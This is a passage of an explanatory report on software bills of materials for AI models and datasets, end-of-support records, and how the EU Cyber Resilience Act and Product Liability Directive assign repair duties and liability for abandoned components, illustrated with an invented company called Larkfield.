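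The two common SBOM formats can list models and datasets. CycloneDX, which the security foundation OWASP develops, has an entry type for each. A model's entry can name the models it came from, refer to its training data and include a model card. The example in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* describes an invented text-to-speech model from "Example Inc.". The entry for its base model has a name and version number but no publisher, and the training dataset's version is "SNAPSHOT", programmers' term for an unfinished copy that may still change. The example does link to a separate list for the base model, which might include the publisher's name, but a reader can reach that list only while the link works.

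Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* requires only two top-level entries, the name of the format and the version of the specification. Naming the product's supplier is optional, and that supplier may be a distributor or repackager. Unless a buyer or regulator asks for more, a valid CycloneDX file can be useless to someone looking for a repair.

The other format, SPDX, comes from a project of the Linux Foundation. Version 3.0.1 divides its fields into nine profiles, of which only the core one is mandatory, according to SPDX (2024). The AI profile covers the frameworks, libraries and other components behind an AI system, and the dataset profile covers a dataset's name, version, sources, licence and statistics. The conformance conditions in SPDX's *AI* and SPDX's *Dataset* concern licences. Each model or dataset must have a declared licence, stated by its publisher, and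 a concluded licence, which the list's compiler believes applies, so a reader can see where the two disagree. A draft of the ISO/IEC edition of SPDX has separate fields called `originatedBy` and `suppliedBy`, much like the distinction that Friedman and Leiserson draw.

The most official guidance on AI is from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), through which the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies cooperate. In May 2026 it published 50 elements, in seven groups, that supplement the general minimum. The elements for a model include its producer, version, hash, licence and training methods, along with a description that can name the model it was derived from.

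The list has less detail on datasets. It has elements for a dataset's name, identifier, hash and licence, but none for its version. The "provenance" element may include the creator, along with details such as how the data was collected and labelled. The most useful element for reporting a flaw is a link to the producer's security.txt, a small file on an organisation's website that gives a contact for security reports. None of the 50 elements is for the date when support ends.

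Friedman and Leiserson object that these are not really minimum elements, because the working group calls them "not mandatory" and some, such as "security controls", are too open-ended to fill in consistently. They would start with a smaller set that companies can complete today. The agencies may well revise the list. The French agency ANSSI expects changes as AI develops, according to its notice *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026).

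### Larkfield's list

Suppose Larkfield's largest customer asks for an SBOM, and an engineer starts filling in entries for the assistant's four main parts. The company and the details are invented.

| Field | Inference server | Classifier | Base model | Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | The cloud firm | Larkfield | The research group, which has lost its funding | Two doctoral students, who have graduated |
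| Obtained from | GitHub | Larkfield's own build | Hugging Face | A university web page, now gone |
| Version | The pinned release | Larkfield's own number | Unknown, because nobody wrote down the commit | None, because the students never numbered it |
| Hash | Same as the published release | Computed from the weights | Computed from Larkfield's copy | Unknown, because Larkfield kept only a merged training file |
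| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Larkfield's own | Apache 2.0 | Unknown |

The engineer can probably recover the version of the base model. As long as the group's repository exists, she can compare the hash of Larkfield's copy with the file hashes in each commit until one matches. If the group deletes its account first, the version stays unknown.

The dataset's producer is harder to name, because CISA wants exactly one organisation in that field and two students made the dataset. The engineer could enter the students' university, but it may never have heard of the dataset. For open-source projects without a clear producer, CISA tells SBOM authors to state that the component is of "unknown provenance". That would be odd here, since Larkfield knows who made the dataset but can't reach them.

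Under CISA's rule, only Larkfield would be listed as the classifier's producer. The G7 group allows several producers and counts companies involved in pre-training or fine-tuning, so the research group would be listed too. I don't think being listed would give the research group any duty to repair the classifier.

The server has the most complete entry, with a value in every required field, but the entry doesn't show that the cloud firm has archived the code and nobody will repair the next flaw. If a researcher publishes a flaw in the server, the customer can still use the list to see at once that the assistant contains that server, and can ask Larkfield, with which it has a contract, what it intends to do.

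A hash can also be less informative when the dataset is a list of links, like LAION-5B. The G7 group gives the example of a hash computed over the dataset file. For LAION-5B, matching hashes would prove that two companies had the same list of links, but not that they had downloaded the same images.

### What publishers declare

Whoever writes an SBOM depends on what publishers have disclosed, which is often incomplete. A publisher can leave Hugging Face's `base_model` tag blank, and over a third of the language models that Liu and colleagues examined had no list of the package versions they needed. An SBOM compiled from the publishers' pages would have the same gaps.

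Companies also withhold information. Friedman and Leiserson note that many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data as a trade secret, so the most widely used models will often have empty fields for the data's origin. Friedman and Leiserson would still keep the fields and have SBOM authors mark the gaps. CISA now asks SBOM authors to distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding. This helps buyers, who can press a company to disclose a dataset but can't get an answer from students who never recorded what they used.

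Friedman and Leiserson suggest that buyers and regulators first require sellers to know what is in their products and to answer questions about it, which would give companies a reason to collect the information. The payment card industry already requires an inventory of third-party software components. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that customers would have to take the seller's word for what an internal inventory contains.

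CISA suggests that an entry for code copied from another project treat the copy as a fork of the original. Such an entry would have connected SGLang's file to vLLM's advisory.

### What a signature proves

A publisher signs a file by combining its hash with a private key that only the publisher holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. CISA's new signature field applies this to the SBOM itself, so a customer can confirm that Larkfield issued the list and that nobody has altered it since. The signature would still be valid if the engineer forgot the dataset, and CISA leaves the accuracy and completeness of the list outside its minimum.

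A provenance record also describes how a component was made. SPDX's build profile covers the inputs, steps, environment and people involved, and CycloneDX's "formulation" section can describe how a model was trained. With such a record for the classifier, Larkfield could have traced the misrouted messages about heaters to the students' dataset much faster.

Neither a signature nor a provenance record commits anyone to future work. If the research group signed its weights in 2023, the signature will still pass the same check in 2030, even if the signer left the university years before. Proof of identity also helps only if the person identified can be trusted. Friedman and Leiserson mention the attack on XZ Utils, a compression library, which investigators traced to a single contributor who is still anonymous. That contributor had gained the right to publish releases, so a valid signature would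 have shown only that the release came from the expected account.

### Publishing the end of support

The Department of Commerce warned in 2021 that software nobody maintains is at the greatest risk of exploitation. Yet neither its minimum fields for a software bill of materials nor CISA's include support status.

SPDX can record a component's support status. An entry's *SupportType* can be `support`, `limitedSupport` or `endOfSupport`, with a date, or `noSupport`, which means that the "consumer assumes any support obligations". Larkfield could use `endOfSupport` for its server and `noSupport` for the base model and the dataset. If the author enters nothing, the value defaults to `noAssertion`, so a blank entry doesn't mean that a component has support.

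An SBOM also describes a product at one moment. If Larkfield had made one while the cloud firm still maintained the server, it would have been correct only until the day the firm stopped. For the same reason, the department recommended keeping vulnerabilities in separate records that tools can match to the SBOM. Two projects now do something similar for the end of support.

Ecma International's *Common Lifecycle Enumeration Specification* (10 December 2025) defines a format for recording events in a component's life, such as a change of name or the end of support for a version. OpenEoX, from the standards consortium OASIS Open, describes a product's whole support policy. OWASP's *Bridging the Gap in Product Lifecycle Management* (2026) lists OpenEoX's four main dates: general release, the end of sales, the end of security support and the end of all support. A scanner could look up each component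 of an SBOM in such records and raise an alert when support ends, even if no one has found a flaw yet. If Ecma's format had existed when TorchServe's owners stopped maintaining it, they could have put their notice in a short file instead of only on their web pages.

Adoption of OpenEoX is at an early stage. OASIS Open (2025) published a white paper on it in April 2025, backed by Cisco, Dell, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, Red Hat and others, and SecurityWeek reported that the group wanted public comments before turning it into a full standard. In September 2026 a Blue Team Con talk, *The End Is Just the Beginning of Better Security* (2026), still introduced it as new. The talk's summary also describes a source of demand, a February 2026 CISA order requiring US federal agencies to identify and replace unsupported edge devices, such as routers and firewalls. The order doesn't cover model servers.

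OASIS Open says OpenEoX covers software and hardware. A company that publishes models could presumably use the same dates, and Microsoft already keeps a retirement schedule for the models it hosts. But two students who have graduated are unlikely to file a notice about a dataset they never promised to support. GitHub and Hugging Face could generate some of these records, since they know when an owner archives a repository or deletes an account.

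## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: who must repair a component with no maintainer

In the European Union, the Cyber Resilience Act requires the company that sells a product to repair any archived server the product contains, even if other people wrote the server and no longer maintain it. The Act came into force in December 2024. According to the timeline in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, companies have had to report attacks and serious incidents since 11 September 2026, and the Act applies in full from 11 December 2027.

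The Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. It is about 80 pages long and, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), contains 67 practical examples aimed mainly at small firms. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the national authorities that enforce it will probably follow the guidance. A draft from March, the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), covers the same questions. The Commission softened several of the draft's passages after a public consultation.

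### Manufacturers, stewards and people with no duties

The Act puts most of its duties on manufacturers. Article 3, as reproduced in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act*, defines a manufacturer as any person or company that develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, for payment or free of charge.

An open-source software steward is a legal person, such as a company or foundation, that supports a piece of free software on a sustained basis and keeps it viable without being its manufacturer. The software must be intended for commercial use, for example as part of other companies' products.

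The Act places no duties on people who contribute code to a project that someone else controls. The draft guidance assigns responsibility for free software to whoever publishes it and has the main say over its development and releases, not to everyone with permission to change the code.

A publisher that controls a project has a manufacturer's duties only if it supplies the software commercially. Charging for the software counts as commercial supply, and so does giving away an app in order to sell other things through it. A company that sells one edition of a program and gives away another is the manufacturer of the paid edition and has a steward's duties for the free one. A donation link does not make a project commercial, even if the donations exceed its costs. But a developer who sends security updates only to donors is in effect charging for them.

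A project also does not become commercial just because a company pays for a new feature or builds the software into a product it sells. A hobbyist whose library is used in a thousand products therefore has no obligations under the Act to the companies that sell them.

Stewards have light duties. A European Commission page on free software lists a security policy, cooperation with the authorities, and reports of exploited flaws and severe incidents. The list does not include repairing flaws. How much a steward has to report depends on what it does for the project. In the draft, a foundation must report attacks if it employs the project's developers, but not if it only handles branding and events. The authorities cannot fine a steward. CMS, a law firm, puts the maximum fine for non-compliance at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover.

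### Which AI products the Act covers

Larkfield's assistant may fall outside the Act because it runs on Larkfield's own machines. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) state that a standalone online service is not a product under the Act. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the final guidance takes the same approach, requiring that customers receive the software and can operate it on their side for the Act to apply. If the shops only open the assistant in a browser, the Act does not require Larkfield to repair anything, and the shops have to rely on their contracts. Many AI products are sold this way. Other EU rules, such as the NIS 2 Directive on network security, cover some online services.

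The position changes if Larkfield supplies a plug-in that each shop adds to its own software and that sends shoppers' messages to Larkfield's machines. The plug-in is a product. The Act treats the remote computing as part of that product if Larkfield designed it, or had it designed, and the plug-in could not work without it. Larkfield did not write the inference server, but it designed the service that includes the server, so the Act probably covers the whole assistant. It would certainly cover a version that the shops ran entirely on their own computers.

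### From the first sale to the end of support

Suppose Larkfield releases the plug-in in January 2028, after the Act applies in full. Before the release, it must assess the security risks and exercise "due diligence" so that other people's components do not make the product insecure. Article 13 extends the due diligence duty to free software that has never been sold. It does not list the checks to make, though an obvious one would be whether anyone still maintains the server. It also does not forbid manufacturers to use unmaintained components.

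The Act also requires manufacturers to produce a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a product's components. National authorities can ask all the manufacturers in a product category for their SBOMs and pool the results to see which free components the EU depends on. They could find, for example, that hundreds of products share one old library.

Once the plug-in is on sale, Larkfield has to handle flaws in it, "including its components", for as long as people can reasonably expect to use it. The minimum is five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. The draft guidance stresses that products with a longer life need longer support. Larkfield must show buyers the month and year in which support ends and keep each security update available for at least ten years.

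If Larkfield chooses a five-year support period, it must provide support until January 2033. If the cloud firm archives the server in early 2029, Larkfield will be without the firm's support for four of those years. Manufacturers may consider how long suppliers will support core components when they set the period, but the five-year minimum still applies. Free servers often get much less than five years of support, as the last release of TorchServe did.

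Suppose that in 2030 Larkfield learns of a flaw in the server that lets outsiders run commands. Article 13 requires Larkfield to report the flaw to whoever makes or maintains the component and to remedy it in its own product. If Larkfield writes a fix, it has to share the code with the maintainer.

Because the repository is archived, Larkfield would have to send the report to the firm's security address, and it may not reach anyone. The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) notes that the final guidance lets manufacturers use established disclosure channels instead of one prescribed process.

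Larkfield must remedy the flaw even if no maintainer replies, and nothing in Article 13 allows it to wait for a reply. It can repair a fork, switch to different server software or find another effective remedy. If it cannot bring the product back into line with the Act's requirements, it must withdraw or recall the product.

The Act does less for other users of the same server. If fifty manufacturers have built it into their products, each has to deal with its own copy. Article 13 requires them to send any fix to the maintainer, but not to publish it or share a fork, so fifty engineers may write the same patch. Larkfield could publish its fork, and if it maintained the fork free of charge, it would probably become the fork's steward.

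Larkfield could also go out of business. It would have to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its customers before it closed, but Article 13 does not assign the repairs to anyone else. Neither the product the shops use nor the server inside it would then have a maintainer.

| Who | Likely position under the Act | Duty to repair the server |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | Manufacturer of the assistant | Yes, in its own product |
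| The cloud firm | Steward while it supported the server, probably nothing after it stopped | No |
| A volunteer who once corrected a bug in the server | Contributor | No |
| The university research group | Probably none | No |
| The two former students | None | No |
| GitHub | Probably none, since the draft gives a package repository no duties | No |

### Reporting an attack

Larkfield has to notify the authorities only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a flaw, or when a severe incident affects the product's security. Reports go through a single online platform to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

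Suppose Larkfield learns at 9:00 on a Monday that attackers are using the server flaw, and blocks outside access to the server on Wednesday.

| Report | Deadline | Larkfield's deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the company becomes aware | Tuesday, 9:00 |
| Notification describing the flaw and the measures taken | 72 hours after the company becomes aware | Thursday, 9:00 |
| Final report on the flaw, its severity and the remedy | 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | Two weeks after Wednesday |

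The last deadline applies if blocking access counts as a mitigating measure, which seems likely. If nobody had found any measure, which is more likely with abandoned software, the final report would have no due date.

According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the Commission considers a company aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. The platform does not yet record when a company becomes aware of an exploited flaw, so companies need to keep their own records.

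Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the reporting rules also cover products that companies sold before December 2027. Until then, Larkfield could have to report an attack on the archived server to ENISA within a day, even though the Act would not yet require it to repair the server.

A component's maintainer may also deny that a flaw exists, as Anyscale did with Ray. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that a cyber threat can exploit, and the definition does not depend on the maintainer's opinion. A company that sold a product with an open Ray dashboard probably could not rely on Anyscale's denial if attackers got in.

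### Two law firms on responsibility for components

Orrick and CMS appear to disagree about how much responsibility a manufacturer has for the third-party software it uses. Orrick reports that, under the guidance, manufacturers do not become responsible for each free component's compliance with the Act. CMS writes that a manufacturer is liable for third-party components "as for its own software".

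The text of the Act supports part of each account. The inference server can be a product in its own right as well as part of Larkfield's product. If the cloud firm sold the server, it would have to assess the server's risks, prepare technical documentation and declare that the server met the Act's requirements. Larkfield does not have to do this on the firm's behalf. According to the draft, a company's use of free software in a paid product does not change how the Act treats the free software itself.

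For flaws in the assistant, however, Article 13 treats code that Larkfield downloaded the same as code that it wrote. CMS is therefore right that, in practice, Larkfield has to deal with a flaw in the server as it would with a flaw in its own code. But CMS derives this from the due diligence duty, which only concerns care in choosing and using components. The duty to handle flaws throughout the support period is the stronger obligation. CMS's statement would be wrong if it meant that Larkfield had to make the server safe for everyone who uses it.

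"Liable" is also a misleading word here, because it suggests compensation. A shopper's claim for damage would come under the EU's Product Liability Directive.

### Whether model weights are software

The Act is less clear about the base model. It defines a component as software or hardware, and software as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code". The draft guidance says computer code generally means machine code, which a processor executes directly, or source code, which people write in a programming language.

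Model weights do not fit either description well. Under a literal reading of the definition, the numbers in a Safetensors file are data, so the duties to check components and report their flaws would not apply to them. A pickle file is harder to classify because it can also contain commands.

There is also a case for including weights, since they determine most of what an AI product does and leaving them out would exempt the part that is hardest to inspect. CMS assumes that models count. It discusses unsafe open models as a risk under the Act and expects that the SBOM will in practice have to list models. Article 12 coordinates the Act's security requirements with those for high-risk systems under the AI Act, so lawmakers evidently expected the Act to cover products containing AI. But that article is about whole products and does not mention weights.

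Neither the Cyber Resilience Act's definitions nor the Commission's explanation of "computer code" settles the matter. The Commission has indicated it may publish further guidance on how the Act and the AI Act interact.

Whether weights count as software matters less for Larkfield than for the research group. Larkfield's assistant includes the classifier, but it also plainly contains software. If an attacker could use a backdoor in the weights to get past Larkfield's checks, this would very likely be a vulnerability in the assistant that Larkfield would have to deal with. The research group published only weights, so if weights are not software, it could hardly be a manufacturer or a steward, even if it had charged for them.

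The Act's security rules would probably not require Larkfield to correct the mislabelled heater messages. A classifier that sends a report of a smoking heater to the wrong place is dangerous, but the mistake gives an attacker nothing to exploit. The rules might require a correction if somebody had planted the labels so that certain messages would avoid human review.

### Retraining and other changes after the sale

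CMS also writes that fine-tuning is a strong indicator of a "substantial modification", which makes whoever carries it out a manufacturer. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change, made after a product first goes on the EU market, that affects the product's compliance with the essential security requirements or alters the purpose for which its maker assessed it.

Larkfield's first round of fine-tuning does not fit this definition. The research group gave its model away without making money from it, so there was no product on the market to modify. Larkfield is a manufacturer anyway, because it sells the assistant under its own name.

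Retraining after the sale could be a substantial modification. Under the draft guidance, the test is whether a change, whatever its size, creates new ways to attack the product, or makes an attack more likely or more harmful, beyond what the original risk assessment covered. In one of the guidance's examples, adding a "remember me" option to a login page is a substantial modification because the program then stores login tokens that a thief could use. These tests suggest the following results for Larkfield.

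| Change after the sale | Substantial modification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with the heater labels corrected | Probably not | The purpose is the same and there is no new way to attack the product |
| Retraining every night on whatever shoppers write | Possibly | Shoppers could poison the training data |
| Letting the classifier approve refunds without a person | Probably | The purpose has changed and attackers have more to gain |
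| Repairing the flaw in the archived server | Probably not | Security updates generally reduce risk |
| Moving to a different server | Possibly | The new server may add connections that Larkfield has not assessed |

Larkfield can avoid some of this if its original risk assessment covers nightly retraining and includes safeguards against poisoned data. Introducing the retraining later should then not count. CMS's "strong indicator" is too broad, since a few thousand extra examples may not affect security.

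The law treats a substantially modified product as new. Larkfield would have to assess the product's compliance again, though it could reuse documents and tests for the unchanged parts. Orrick reports that the company must also reconsider the support period, which does not automatically restart.

If Larkfield first sold a version before 11 December 2027, only the Act's reporting duties apply to it unless Larkfield substantially modifies it after that date. For downloadable software, every later copy of the same version counts as sold on the date of the first sale. Larkfield could therefore keep selling an old version for years with the archived server inside it, and the Act would not require it to repair the server.

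Under the draft guidance, replacing an abandoned server in an old product could have brought the whole product under the Act if the replacement introduced new risks. This gave companies a reason to leave old products alone. The Cybersecurity Coalition objected that a security update might bring a whole product under the Act. Under the final guidance, only the part that the company has substantially modified has to comply.

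### What open-source groups objected to

Free software developers had worried about the Act since it surfaced in 2022. In *Tracking CRA implementation for Free and Open Source Software and its Stewards*, Aertsen describes watching for unintended effects on free software and credits many independent voices in the community with helping to address them during the negotiations.

According to TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU's Cyber Resilience Act*, seven foundations, including those behind Apache, Python and Rust, helped bring about the steward category. Mike Milinkovich, head of the Eclipse Foundation, said that "in general, we are pleased with the outcome". The final law also excludes contributors and free software that nobody monetises. The Commission clarified in its guidance that common ways of sharing code between projects can fall within its definition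 of free software.

It is not fully settled what a steward must do or who counts as one. heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* describes a white paper in which an open-source working group tried to explain a steward's duties in practice. The Cybersecurity Coalition had asked the Commission to state that an organisation giving a project only incidental help is not its steward, but the final guidance does not include this statement. A company may decide not to help at all for fear of becoming a steward, though a steward's duties are light and carry no fines.

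There is little evidence about how ready companies are. ENISA worked with small firms in summer 2026 and found that more of them knew about the Act than could comply with it, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, which gives no figures. The site offers compliance tools, so it has some interest in the finding, but the finding is plausible given the state of the technical standards. Companies that follow an officially recognised standard are presumed to comply, and by late July the EU had recognised none for this Act. cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* lists the two core standards, on secure development and on handling vulnerabilities, as due by 31 October 2026, and some others a year later.

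### Why many projects have no steward

OpenSSF's *Stewards Playbook*, a guide for organisations that support free software, states that "not every project needs a Steward" under the Act, and that an organisation can publish free software without having any duties under it.

Only an organisation can be a steward, so the many projects run by individuals cannot have one. OpenSSF's *Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) Brief Guide for Open Source Software (OSS) Developers* says that people who publish code in their own repositories, and do not try to make money from it, do not have to worry about the Act. That is reasonable for a volunteer, who could not promise five years of repairs, but it also means that a library can be in thousands of products while nobody upstream is legally responsible for it.

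A project that belongs to an organisation may not have a steward either. An organisation is a steward only if it sets out to support the software on a sustained basis and the software is meant for commercial use. Microsoft, for example, is probably not the steward of its prototype Sarathi-Serve, because it never undertook to maintain the software. A foundation can be the steward of some projects it hosts and have no duties for others.

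A company also appears to stop being a steward when it stops supporting the software. Hugging Face used TGI in its own paid services and published it free of charge. In the draft's examples, a company that does this with a library it maintains is the library's steward. But a steward must provide sustained support and ensure that its software stays viable, and it is hard to say that a company does this after archiving the software. Hosting code can be a form of support, but hosting an archive does not keep the software viable in any useful sense. Even if the company remained a steward, it would not have to repair anything.

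Two EU measures could help, though neither requires anyone to repair abandoned software. *Article 25 Security attestation of free and open-source software* (Springlex, 2024) lets the Commission set up voluntary programmes in which developers, users or other third parties assess whether such software meets the Act's requirements. In January 2026, members of a working group were preparing a proposal (Eclipse Foundation, 2026). Under such a programme, one company could assess an old server and spare others some of the checking, but somebody would still need to repair any flaw found after the assessment.

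The other measure concerns support for the projects themselves. In an annex to *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy*, the European Commission proposes to count new stewardship organisations in priority areas and to track the share of critical dependencies that receive active support through an Open Source Maintenance Instrument. An archived model server would benefit only if it were on the EU's list of critical dependencies.

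## The EU Product Liability Directive: who pays when a free component causes damage

The Cyber Resilience Act can force Larkfield to repair the archived server, but it does not entitle shoppers to compensation if an attack happens before the repair. Consumers can claim compensation under the EU's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It replaces a 1985 law and covers products that companies put on the EU market from 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the old law, so both laws will apply for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

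Under the Directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was at fault.

### What counts as a product

Article 4 counts software as a product. According to the recitals (the numbered explanations before the articles), this applies whether the software runs on the customer's device or on the company's servers. The Directive therefore covers Larkfield's assistant even if the shops only open it in a browser. Browser-only access would probably put the assistant outside the Cyber Resilience Act, so Larkfield could have to pay for damage the assistant causes even without a duty under that Act to repair it.

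Under the Directive, information is not a product, and Recital 13 gives media files, e-books and "the mere source code of software" as examples of information. The students' dataset is almost certainly information, so they would not be liable for its wrong labels even if they had sold it. It is less clear whether model weights are a product, since the recital treats AI systems as software but doesn't mention weights. This uncertainty doesn't help Larkfield, because its classifier runs as part of its product.

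A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. Under recital 32, a security vulnerability can be enough to make a product defective. Warnings can't make a defective product safe, so Larkfield would not avoid liability by disclosing in its terms that the assistant contains unmaintained software.

### Free software inside a paid product

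Article 2 excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Contributing code or posting it on an open repository doesn't normally count as putting it on the market. Charging for it does, and so does requiring users' personal data for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

Recital 15 covers a situation almost identical to Larkfield's. If a manufacturer builds non-commercial free software into a commercial product, an injured person can claim from that manufacturer for defects in the free software, but not from the people who wrote it. Article 8 makes the manufacturer liable for any defective component that it integrated or allowed others to integrate.

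The research group and the volunteers who contributed to the server therefore owe the shopper nothing. The cloud firm's position is less certain, because a lawyer could argue that it gave the server away to attract customers to its paid services. The Directive's definition of commercial supply includes free supply, and the recitals don't cover this business model. A company that shipped an abandoned server to paying customers, as Amazon did with TorchServe in its containers, would find it harder to rely on the exclusion.

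### Flaws that surface after the sale

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. Article 11 removes this defence when the defect is a lack of updates that were needed for safety and within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, directly or through someone else.

In the earlier example, Larkfield releases its plug-in in January 2028 and learns in 2030 of a flaw in the archived server. The test is whether Larkfield could update its own product, and it could have done so by repairing a fork or moving to another server, even if no corrected version of the archived server existed. The defence would probably fail anyway, because the coding error was already in the server in 2028, though nobody had noticed it.

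Larkfield could also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the flaw with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what Larkfield's engineers knew. This defence will rarely succeed for an ordinary coding error in public source code. Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

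Recital 51 states that the Directive doesn't oblige anyone to supply updates. But manufacturers can be liable for damage caused by the lack of them, possibly for longer than the Cyber Resilience Act requires support. In the example, Larkfield's support period ends in January 2033. Injured people generally have three years to start proceedings after learning about the damage, the defect and who is liable, up to a limit of ten years after the product went on the market, which here means January 2038. A court might decide that the public can expect less safety from a product after its published support date, but that question is open.

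The attacker's part in the damage doesn't reduce Larkfield's liability. Under Article 13, liability is not reduced when a third party also contributed, and recital 55 gives the exploitation of a vulnerability as an example.

### Proving the defect

Few shoppers could show what went wrong inside an inference server. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes the product is defective if the company refuses, or if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. A breach of the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements could therefore make the shopper's case much easier. Larkfield can try to rebut either presumption.

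Germany has gone further by also letting its courts order people outside the lawsuit, including suppliers and software providers, to disclose evidence, as A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains. A former maintainer who owes no compensation might still have to search old emails for reports of the flaw, though German law lets third parties protect their trade secrets.

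### One attack, two kinds of victim

Suppose one of Larkfield's customers is a photo book company. Shoppers store family pictures on its website, and the assistant can open their accounts to answer questions about orders. In 2030 an attacker uses the server flaw to delete one shopper's pictures and the shop's order records. The shopper pays a specialist €700 to recover some of the pictures from a broken hard drive. The website is down for three days, and the shop loses €40,000 in sales and spends €5,000 rebuilding its records. Its contract limits Larkfield's liability to €6,000.

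| Loss | Under the Directive | Other route |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper's €700 recovery bill | Larkfield pays, and possibly the shop | Contract with the shop |
| Shopper's distress over the lost pictures | Depends on national law | Depends on national law |
| Personal data that the attacker copied | Nothing | Data protection law |
| Shop's €40,000 in lost sales | Nothing | Contract with Larkfield |
| Shop's €5,000 for rebuilding records | Nothing | Contract with Larkfield |

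The shopper can claim from Larkfield even if she never bought anything from it, because Article 5 protects any natural person harmed by a defective product. If the shop presented the assistant as its own software, the shop could also count as a manufacturer, and she could collect the full amount from either company. If the shop paid her, it could then seek reimbursement from Larkfield under national law. If the shop is only a distributor, it becomes liable when she can't identify a responsible company in the EU and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request.

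She would get nothing for pictures she could restore free of charge from a backup, or for pictures she used in her work, even if she also used them privately. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) describes the Directive as covering data "not used exclusively for professional purposes", but that is the rule for physical property. Recital 22 excludes data with any professional use.

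The shop can't claim under the Directive because it is a company. A sole trader is a natural person, but still couldn't recover the lost sales or the cost of the business records. The shop has to rely on its contract, and if the €6,000 limit is valid, it bears €39,000 of the loss. In some countries a court might set the limit aside if Larkfield had been grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a published flaw for a year.

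The shopper whose kitchen burned after the classifier misrouted her message about a smoking heater might also have a claim against Larkfield. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, the Product Liability Directive covers unsafe behaviour whether or not an attacker could exploit it. She would find it hard to prove that a person would have answered in time to prevent the fire. The heater's manufacturer could be liable for the same damage, and she could sue both.

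### What "as is" does in a licence

Larkfield will want the cloud firm to share the cost, but the server's licence makes that difficult. TorchServe uses Apache 2.0, which provides the software "as is", without warranties, and excludes contributors' liability for damage unless the law requires it or they have accepted it in writing. The MIT licence, under which DeepSeek released R1, has similar terms. Meta's licence for its Llama models also requires users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims over their use of the models.

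These clauses divide the risk between the publisher and whoever accepts the licence. Larkfield got the server for free and in return normally can't demand a repair or recover its losses from the publisher. National law may limit such clauses, particularly for deliberate or grossly negligent harm.

The shopper never accepted the licence, so it can't take away her claim. Even if she had accepted a disclaimer, for instance in the shop's terms, it would fail because Article 15 bars companies from limiting or excluding their liability to an injured person by contract. The Directive excludes non-commercial free software, so a volunteer is safe from her claim even without the words "as is". If a court found that the cloud firm had supplied the server commercially, the licence would not protect the firm from her claim.

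The Directive lets a manufacturer agree not to seek reimbursement from a small business that supplied a software component. The stated aim is to support innovation by small software firms. For larger suppliers, the effect of such an agreement depends on national law.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

EU countries have to write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. At least five of the 27 had adopted laws by early December. Hungary did so in December 2025, and Reed Smith reports that Lithuania and Croatia followed in June and July 2026. Germany published its act on 27 October. Latvia's parliament, the Saeima, passed its law two days later, according to its announcement *Stiprina patērētāju tiesības saņemt atlīdzību par kaitējumu*. The number may be higher, since bills in Slovakia and the Netherlands were heading for adoption in the autumn.

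Several countries will be late in implementing the directive. Sweden's bill would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Ireland's government has said it will meet the deadline, but it had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In early November, Eversheds Sutherland found no significant progress in France or Spain.

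The delay matters because a directive binds governments, so injured people generally can't enforce it against a private company until a government passes the necessary law. In the meantime, national courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and injured people may be able to seek compensation from the state for the delay.

Even in countries that transpose the directive on time, nobody yet knows how courts will treat software. According to the German news report *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, the first judgments are expected to clarify when a software error justifies a claim.

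### The United States

American product liability is mostly state law. As in the EU, strict liability doesn't depend on fault. It generally covers injuries and damage to property other than the product itself. Most states apply some form of the economic loss rule, which leaves purely financial losses to contract law. Courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death, but only for defects in the app's design, not for the ideas expressed in its conversations.

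An American shopper who lost her pictures would probably have to prove negligence or rely on the shop's terms of service, which often exclude such losses. Businesses face similar obstacles. After a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024, Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike argued that their contract limited its liability to a few million dollars. Delta sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge let its gross negligence claim proceed.

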